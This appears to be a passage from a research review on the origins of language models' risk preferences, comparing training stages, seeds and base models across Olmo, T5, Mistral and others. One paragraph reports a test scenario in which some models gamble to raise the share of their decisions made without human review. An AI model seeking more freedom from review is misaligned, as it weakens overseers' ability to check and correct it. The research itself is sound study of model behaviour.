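*Olmo 3* (2025), the model family's technical report, describes a Think version that writes out its reasoning before it answers and an Instruct version that does not. Ge and colleagues tested checkpoints of both after SFT, after DPO and at the end of reinforcement learning. These are the β values for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Version and stage | Stated odds (gains / losses) | Payoff lists (gains / losses) |
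|---|---|---|
| Think, after SFT | 1,000 / 509 | 22 / 11 |
| Think, after DPO | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 824 |
| Think, final | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 309 / 130 | 1.41 / 0.01 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 320 / 142 | 2.86 / 0.07 |
| Instruct, final | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |

When the odds are stated, the two versions already differ after SFT, and later stages change them much less. The researchers found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning, and they hypothesise that the versions diverge during SFT. The payoff-list results fit this hypothesis less well. The Think version's β for gains rose from 22 to the maximum during DPO, so this stage may have helped with the harder task. But the formula described the SFT checkpoint's choices poorly, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

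A further complication is that the Instruct version starts from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, so it learned from the reasoning examples first and became less consistent later. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the Instruct version's own SFT then used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. That training may have weakened a tendency to maximise expected value. Alternatively, the model may still have the tendency but no longer be able to work out the expected values, because it answers without writing its reasoning.

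The Olmo comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, because the two versions differ both in their parameters and in whether they reason before answering. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* varies only whether the models reason, by inserting an empty reasoning block into the Think models' replies so that they must answer immediately. However, it measures the variety of answers, not choices between gambles.

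Imitation could also explain the divergence. The Think version's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version's examples came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Ge and colleagues place DeepSeek-R1 in their reasoning group and GPT-4.1 in their conversational group, so each Olmo version may have copied the way its teacher models choose. Olmo would then have acquired the behaviour during SFT, but it would have originated in the training of other developers' models.

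Four RL-Zero variants of Olmo avoid this problem because the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. Ge and colleagues did not test these variants.

### The reasoning model that utility functions could not predict

Wang and colleagues fitted utility functions to six open models, and their results seem to contradict the finding that reasoning models are predictable. The functions did worst on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model with reasoning skills distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The best function predicted only 60.1 percent of its held-out choices, compared with 73.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yet Ge and colleagues' formula reproduced the choices of a model with almost the same name nearly perfectly when the odds were stated.

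Size does not explain the conflict, because both experiments included reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Distillation alone does not explain it either, because Olmo's Think version had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces by the end of SFT, and the formula fitted its choices very well when the odds were stated.

The answer format is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues cut off replies after 50 tokens, whereas Ge and colleagues allowed 1,024. Wang and colleagues also showed the distilled model example questions with one-letter answers, so that it would reply in the same way. This left a model trained to reason at length almost no room to do so. They report that reasoning models often got stuck without giving a final answer, as one would expect with so short a limit.

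However, a model can choose consistently without writing out its reasoning. After DPO on choices from a target utility function, the distilled model matched the target on 85 to 95 percent of new two-option lotteries, depending on the function. Its low score before that training may mean that it had learned to choose well only when it reasoned first.

The two experiments also measured predictability differently. Ge and colleagues' questions with stated odds contain only six distinct choices, ignoring differences in order and explanations, and a formula with four free parameters can fit these easily. Wang and colleagues used thousands of lotteries with random prizes and probabilities. They also scored individual answers, so if a model chooses its preferred option only 60 percent of the time, no function can predict more than 60 percent of its choices. Ge and colleagues averaged ten answers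 to each question, which removes much of this randomness.

The 60.1 percent figure also understates how predictable the distilled model's choices were. Epstein-Zin utility predicted just 31.2 percent of them correctly. Since each question had two options, reversing every prediction would have given an accuracy of 68.8 percent, higher than for any function reported. Accuracy that far below chance suggests a fault in the fitting.

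### Newer tests

Tak and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning at the time of the choice. They checked several model families against four axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity, which rules out preference cycles. Models that wrote out their thinking before answering followed the axioms more often than models that did not. This is evidence of more coherent preferences, but not of risk neutrality.

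The researchers then estimated the risk preferences of Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled. The model switched abruptly from choosing the sure amount to choosing the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value became higher. Its utility exponent was close to 1, its probability weights were nearly accurate, and it showed little loss aversion. The switch may look more abrupt than it would in normal use because the researchers always selected the most probable next token instead of sampling.

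Qwen3-4B was less neutral when it had to choose between a known even chance of winning and a gamble with unknown odds. It strongly preferred the known chance. If the model assumed the unknown odds were also even, the two options were equally good, and a slight leaning towards the known one would be enough to produce this result.

Reasoning also made the model responsive to roles. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it refused nearly every gamble. In a published trace, the larger Qwen3-8B treats fear as a reason to choose the safe option. A reasoning model may therefore use its reasoning to maximise expected value by default, and to work out what a frightened person would do when prompted to feel fear.

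OpenAI's models have moved towards risk neutrality over several generations, even without their built-in reasoning modes. Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen of them on an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as neutral in this test. Among the smallest models, it fell from 8.97 tokens to 7.06 by GPT-5.4 before also approaching neutrality.

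The researchers suggest that newer models increasingly calculate expected value, and that their choices are stable because a calculation gives the same result however someone words the question. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt made the calculation easier, for instance by showing all the sure amounts together. This supports the explanation, but OpenAI changed much else between generations, so we cannot attribute the trend to reasoning training alone.

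A model can correctly calculate that a gamble has the higher expected value and still reject it, as Claude Opus 5 did in one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios. In the scenario, a teachers' pension fund chooses between a certain annual return and an even chance of 12 or 2 percent. When the certain return was 6 percent, Opus 5 calculated that the gamble averaged 7 percent but turned it down. Its stated reason was that a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good.

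In another scenario, an AI system can either accept the right to make 14 percent of its decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of raising that share to 80 percent or setting it at 10 percent. Opus 5 calculated that the gamble averaged 45 percent but chose the guaranteed 14 percent, reasoning that more autonomy was not necessarily better. When the guaranteed share was 34 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol both took the gamble because its average was higher.

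Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reveal why a model made its choice. But Opus 5's arithmetic was correct, so a failure to calculate cannot explain its caution. The difference probably depends on whether a model treats the expected value as the final answer or as one consideration among several, and training on mathematics problems does not necessarily determine that.

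## Experiments that could separate the origins

Developers can make a model cautious or bold by training it on chosen gambles, but this does not explain why released models differ in their attitudes to risk. Those models also differ in pretraining text, size and post-training. To separate these influences, researchers have to change one at a time.

If a risk preference comes from pretraining text, it should already exist in the base model and persist through different kinds of fine-tuning. If it comes from post-training, models built on the same base should diverge when tuned differently, and models built on different bases should become more alike when tuned on the same data. Experiments on other traits have found both patterns.

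### Measuring every checkpoint

The easiest experiment is to ask every published checkpoint of an open model the same questions. Ge and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, but they started after SFT and so left out the base model. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) included the base model but studied arbitrary choices instead of gambles.

In one experiment, researchers wrote 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and gave each one to the model 30 times. They then asked for the same thing in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. A model has a bias if it gives the same answer to more than 65 percent of the direct requests. The bias is "deep" if that rate, multiplied by the share of reworded requests that produce the same answer, exceeds 0.40, and "shallow" otherwise. After supervised fine-tuning,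 Olmo 3 had a deep bias towards the monarch butterfly, which it chose in all the direct requests and 93 percent of the reworded ones. Its bias towards 42 as a random number was shallow, because it chose 42 in 73 percent of the direct requests but only 13 percent of the reworded ones.

Deep biases, which survive rewording, affected 9.8 percent of requests in the base model, 10.8 percent after SFT and 12.6 percent at the end of training. Shallow biases rose from 8.0 to 25.0 and then 38.9 percent over the same stages. The SFT model's favourite answer matched the base model's in 62 percent of the deepest cases, compared with 21 percent of the shallowest. Pretraining therefore seems to be the main source of deep biases, though the two models' favourite answers differed in more than a third of even the deepest cases.

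A similar test for risk would present one gamble in 30 settings to every checkpoint. Nobody knows whether the pattern found with butterflies also holds for gambles. If it does, an attitude that a model shows in every task would probably come from pretraining, while one that depends on the wording would more often come from later training. Many of the attitudes in the 50-model survey depend on the task, so they might come from later training.

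Political preferences show the opposite pattern. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that six of seven base models were close to neutral towards China. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the odds of a pro-China answer were about 0.9 to 1 in the base model and 18 to 1 in the chat model. A trait can therefore emerge almost entirely after pretraining, and results for one trait are weak evidence about another.

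Checkpoint comparisons also assume that the base model has had no post-training, which may be false. The seventh base model, GLM 4, had much stronger preferences than the other six, and its developers may have mixed instruction data into its pretraining. Qwen2.5 is a clearer case. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that the model's developers used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Qwen2.5 7B was one of the two base models that Wang and colleagues compared with their tuned versions, so their comparison may understate the effect of post-training.

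A base model may also have a tendency that its answers do not reveal. The same paper studied cues that can sway a model, such as a user's suggestion of an answer. Apart from Qwen, the base models almost never followed these cues, but their tuned versions did. The base models' activations still helped predict which prompts would sway the tuned version. They improved only slightly on predictions from the question without the cue, by at most 0.09 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Researchers could similarly test whether a base model's activations predict which gambles its tuned version will accept.

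### Comparing models with the same base

Another approach is to compare versions of one base model that were given different post-training, which keeps pretraining fixed. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a paper on predicting people's opinions, recommends this design and calls a simple comparison of base and tuned models "soft evidence".

The 50-model survey contains an accidental example. Hugging Face built Zephyr-7B-Beta from Mistral 7B v0.1, using SFT on conversations written by a chatbot and then DPO on answers that GPT-4 had rated. Mistral made its own Instruct v0.1 model from the same base. Instruct v0.2 comes from a revised base, so it matches Zephyr less closely.

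| Model | Questionnaire | Gneezy-Potters bet | Eckel-Grossman | Real investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 8.11 | $3.62 | 3.02 | 6.06 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 7.33 | $2.73 | 4.93 | 5.11 |

Zephyr and Instruct v0.1 differ by $2.03 in the Gneezy-Potters task. The standard deviation of average bets across all 50 models is about $2.08, so sharing a base model did not make these two especially similar. Post-training is the obvious explanation, although differences in prompt format or sampling temperature could contribute. Zephyr is more willing to take risks on the questionnaire, and slightly more willing in real investment, but less willing in the other two tasks, so its training did not simply raise or lower its willingness to take risks.

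MopeyMule, the gloomy version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that bet far less than Meta's original, is an even closer match to the original because its maker edited the finished model's parameters without training it on new examples. Both models have the same size, pretraining and post-training by Meta, so none of these can explain the difference in their bets. The edit shows that changing a model's tone can be enough to change how much it bets, but it is not evidence that tone explains the differences between other models.

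### Neutral data and new seeds

An experiment on tuning also needs a control that uses neutral examples, which the HHH experiment lacked. Suppose, for illustration, that Mistral's average bet fell from $5.65 to $3.00 when it was trained on recipes, but to $1.05 when it was trained on ethics instead. The ethical content would then account for $1.95 of the drop, and the other $2.65 would be an effect of fine-tuning on any small dataset.

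Dhoot and colleagues came close to such a control when they applied several training methods to the same four models. Training on a constitution changed the models' stated attitudes to risk far more than the other methods did, including supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone therefore cannot explain the effect of the constitutions. However, after training with the other methods, two of the four models often ran out of space before choosing an option, which makes some of the comparisons unreliable.

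Researchers also need to repeat the tuning with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the training examples. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce slightly different models. Asking one tuned model the same question 100 times does not measure this variation, because all 100 answers come from a single training run.

### Two bases and two tuning sets

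To compare the influence of the base with that of the tuning data, researchers can combine two bases with two datasets. The following numbers are invented. Bases A and B each go through tuning on dataset X and, separately, on dataset Y, and the four resulting models invest these average amounts out of $10:

| | Tuning set X | Tuning set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | $2 | $6 |
| Base B | $3 | $7 |

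Replacing base A with base B adds $1 for either dataset, and replacing dataset X with dataset Y adds $4 for either base, so it makes sense to say that the tuning data matters four times as much as the base.

Now suppose that base B invests only $3 after tuning on Y. Switching from X to Y still adds $4 for base A but has no effect on base B. The average effect is $2, which is wrong for both. Base B invests $1 more than base A after tuning on X, but $3 less after tuning on Y. The effect of each stage depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction, so neither stage accounts for a fixed share of the result.

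Random variation between runs can hide a small effect or create a false interaction. If runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of $1.50, three runs for each combination of base and tuning give the average effect of the base a standard error of about $0.87. An effect of $4 would be clear, but an effect of $1 could easily be due to chance. Nine runs for each combination would reduce the standard error to $0.50. Interactions are harder to detect because the difference between the two tuning effects has twice the standard error of the average base effect.

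### The cross-tuning experiment

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment of this type on cognitive biases and called the method cross-tuning. Their base models were OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and Google's older T5-11B. The fine-tuning datasets were Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks with single answers. They reduced Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

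OLMo's developers originally fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, and T5's developers used Flan. Itzhak and his co-authors fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately, with three random seeds for each pairing, producing 12 models. To save computation, they trained only adapters, using a method called LoRA.

The experiments covered 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each, set in companies and other organisations. Every test compares a neutral question with one designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the neutral version asks what percentage of a resource to allocate, and the other version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The score runs from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a bias in the expected direction and zero means no systematic difference.

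Some biases varied greatly with the random seed. Three T5 models fine-tuned on Flan with different seeds scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 for the endowment effect (overvaluing things because one owns them). All three scored 51 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so models that look equally capable can have opposite biases.

Averaging the three runs helped only partly. Across the biases, the averages correlated at 0.49 with the scores of the developers' own tuned OLMo and at 0.59 with those of the developers' tuned T5. The seeds are one reason for the mismatch, and the use of LoRA and the smaller Flan dataset could be others.

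To compare the influence of the base model and the tuning data, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and tested whether the points formed tighter groups when sorted by base or by dataset. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Sorting by base gave 0.104, sorting by dataset gave 0.028, and random sorting gave 0.014. With a separate score for each test scenario, the values were 0.066 for base and 0.034 for dataset, both statistically significant. An algorithm that grouped the models without using information about their origins also separated them by base, with two exceptions.

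Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments. Their data support the claim that pretraining matters more better than the claim that the adjustments are minor. The groups overlap heavily (silhouette score 0.104), and models with different bases were only about 12 percent farther apart than models with the same base.

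The variation in the published averages can be divided in the same way as in the invented example. Across the 32 biases, the base accounts for about 45 percent of the variation between the four combinations, the tuning data for 30 percent and their interaction for 26 percent. After subtracting an estimate of the random variation between seeds, the base accounts for a little over half, the tuning data for about a quarter and the interaction for just under a fifth. The base clearly had the largest influence overall, but about half of the variation involved the tuning data, either alone or through its interaction with the base.

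The experiment also cannot show that the base model's influence comes from pretraining text alone, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture too. Using LoRA may also have made the base model seem more influential, since it can limit how far fine-tuning changes a model.

The researchers tried to address these problems with six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are similar in size and design. Those groups had tuned all the parameters on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Grouping the models by base again worked better than grouping them by tuning data, with a silhouette score of 0.096 compared with 0.014. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if grouping by base scored highest of all ten, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

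### Which of the biases concern risk

Only a few of the 32 biases have much to do with risk. They include loss aversion and the certainty effect, which is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one with a higher value. They also include the disposition effect, which is selling winning investments too early and keeping losing ones, and risk compensation, which is taking more risks when protections are in place. The table gives averages over three seeds for these biases and, for comparison, the framing effect, in which choices change when only the description of the options changes.

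| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Disposition effect | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Risk compensation | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The paper's general conclusion can be correct about the overall pattern, but it does not hold for loss aversion, the bias that matters most here. Loss aversion follows the tuning data, since all six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than all six tuned on Flan, though the closest two scores were 0.02 and 0.01. The framing effect follows the base model just as consistently, with all six OLMo models above all six T5 models.

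There are reasons to doubt the loss-aversion result, however. Even if the data had no effect, there is roughly a 7 percent chance that at least one of the 32 biases would separate perfectly by dataset. The developers' own OLMo model, which they had also tuned on Tulu-2, scored −0.02 for loss aversion. The framing result has a similar problem, because the developers' tuned T5 scored 0.44, higher than their tuned OLMo at 0.35.

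The T5 models averaged 0.09 on the certainty effect and the OLMo models −0.04, which suggests that the effect depends on the base model. But a difference of this size could easily be chance, and the sign changed between seeds in three of the four combinations of base model and tuning data. Risk compensation scores are all close to zero. Disposition effect scores depend more on the tuning data than on the base model, but they also vary considerably between seeds.

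Even a clear result would not show how risk-averse these models are, because a bias score measures how much a model's answer changes between two versions of a question. A model that always takes the safe option gets a certainty score of zero, and so does one that always takes the gamble. Cross-tuning for risk would have to use gambles paired with many different sure amounts, so that researchers could estimate each model's certainty equivalent and choice consistency.

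The choice of tuning data also matters. Tulu-2 and Flan were not designed to teach an attitude to risk, and Baines and colleagues' dispatcher experiments suggest that a few examples aimed directly at the tested choice could have a much larger effect.

### Changing the pretraining mixture

Cross-tuning compares whole base models, so it cannot isolate the effect of pretraining text. That would require changing only the text, as Tice and colleagues did in their work on AI safety. Itzhak and colleagues considered this design but rejected it as too expensive. Arithmetic-GPT is a small example of this design, but the model did not make choices itself.

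*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) made the design feasible by using models with only 150 million or 1 billion parameters. It studied solutions to mathematics problems, not risk, but it gives an example of training stages interacting.

The pretraining mixtures included up to three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code in two different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 explains them in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell from a model's answer which collection it was imitating. After pretraining, they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in any style.

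The models nevertheless came to use mostly one style, usually within a single pass through the training problems. In one experiment, a small model initially wrote 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style, but ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix but moved to OpenMathInstruct1 instead, even though its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy fell.

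Model size also changed the outcome. With all three collections in the mixture, the 150-million-parameter model ended up answering mostly in TinyGSM's code, while the 1-billion-parameter model ended up answering mostly in ordinary language. The researchers suggest that the larger model was better able to reach correct answers without code.

The final style depended on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining supplied the styles and affected which one reinforcement learning would make dominant. Testing the base models would not have been enough to predict the result, because the two mixtures produced similar styles at first and opposite styles later.

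When choosing between gambles, a base model might sometimes calculate expected values and sometimes repeat common advice about playing it safe. Training on mathematics could strengthen the habit of calculating, but the size of the effect would depend on how well the base model already calculated them. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by classifying the reasoning in a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

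Preference optimisation can introduce a second base model, because developers usually make reward models by further training an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma by using each to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships.

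The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma base models. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both families, using the same preference data and settings, and found the difference surprisingly durable. If attitudes to risk behave the same way, a reward model could pass the leanings of its base model on to a model trained from a different base. A cross-tuning experiment with RLHF should therefore vary the reward model's base separately from the base of the model being trained.

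### Predictions and tests

The table lists what each explanation predicts about risk preferences, the experiment that would best test it, and how far researchers have got. "None found" means a limited search found no published example.

| Candidate | Prediction | Decisive test | Has anyone run it for risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Differences shrink or change direction when the wording, order or answer format changes | The same gambles in many wordings and formats, with the options in both orders | Partly. Mikaelson and colleagues still found differences, but some depended on the task |
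| Pretraining text | The preference changes with the text and persists after identical post-training | Change only the pretraining mixture, then test before and after the same post-training | None found. Zhao and colleagues did this for solution styles |
| Model size | Larger models switch from the gamble to the sure amount at a different point, even when the prompt states the expected values | Base models of several sizes, trained on the same text | None found |
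| Instruction and safety tuning | Different bases become more alike after the same tuning, and ethical examples have more effect than neutral ones | Cross-tuning with several seeds and a neutral-data control | None found. Itzhak and colleagues cross-tuned models but measured cognitive biases |
| Direct training on risky choices | Choices follow the utility function used to label the training data | Train copies of one base on labels from different utility functions | Yes. Wang and colleagues found the predicted effect, but developers' own data remain unknown |
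| Reasoning training | The same base chooses more consistently and more often maximises expected value after this training | Train copies of one base with and without reasoning data, then test both with and without written reasoning | Partly. Ge and colleagues compared related models whose other training also differed |
| Chance during training | Identical tuning produces different preferences when the seed changes | Repeat the same tuning with many seeds and measure choices between gambles | None found. Itzhak and colleagues used three seeds for cognitive biases |
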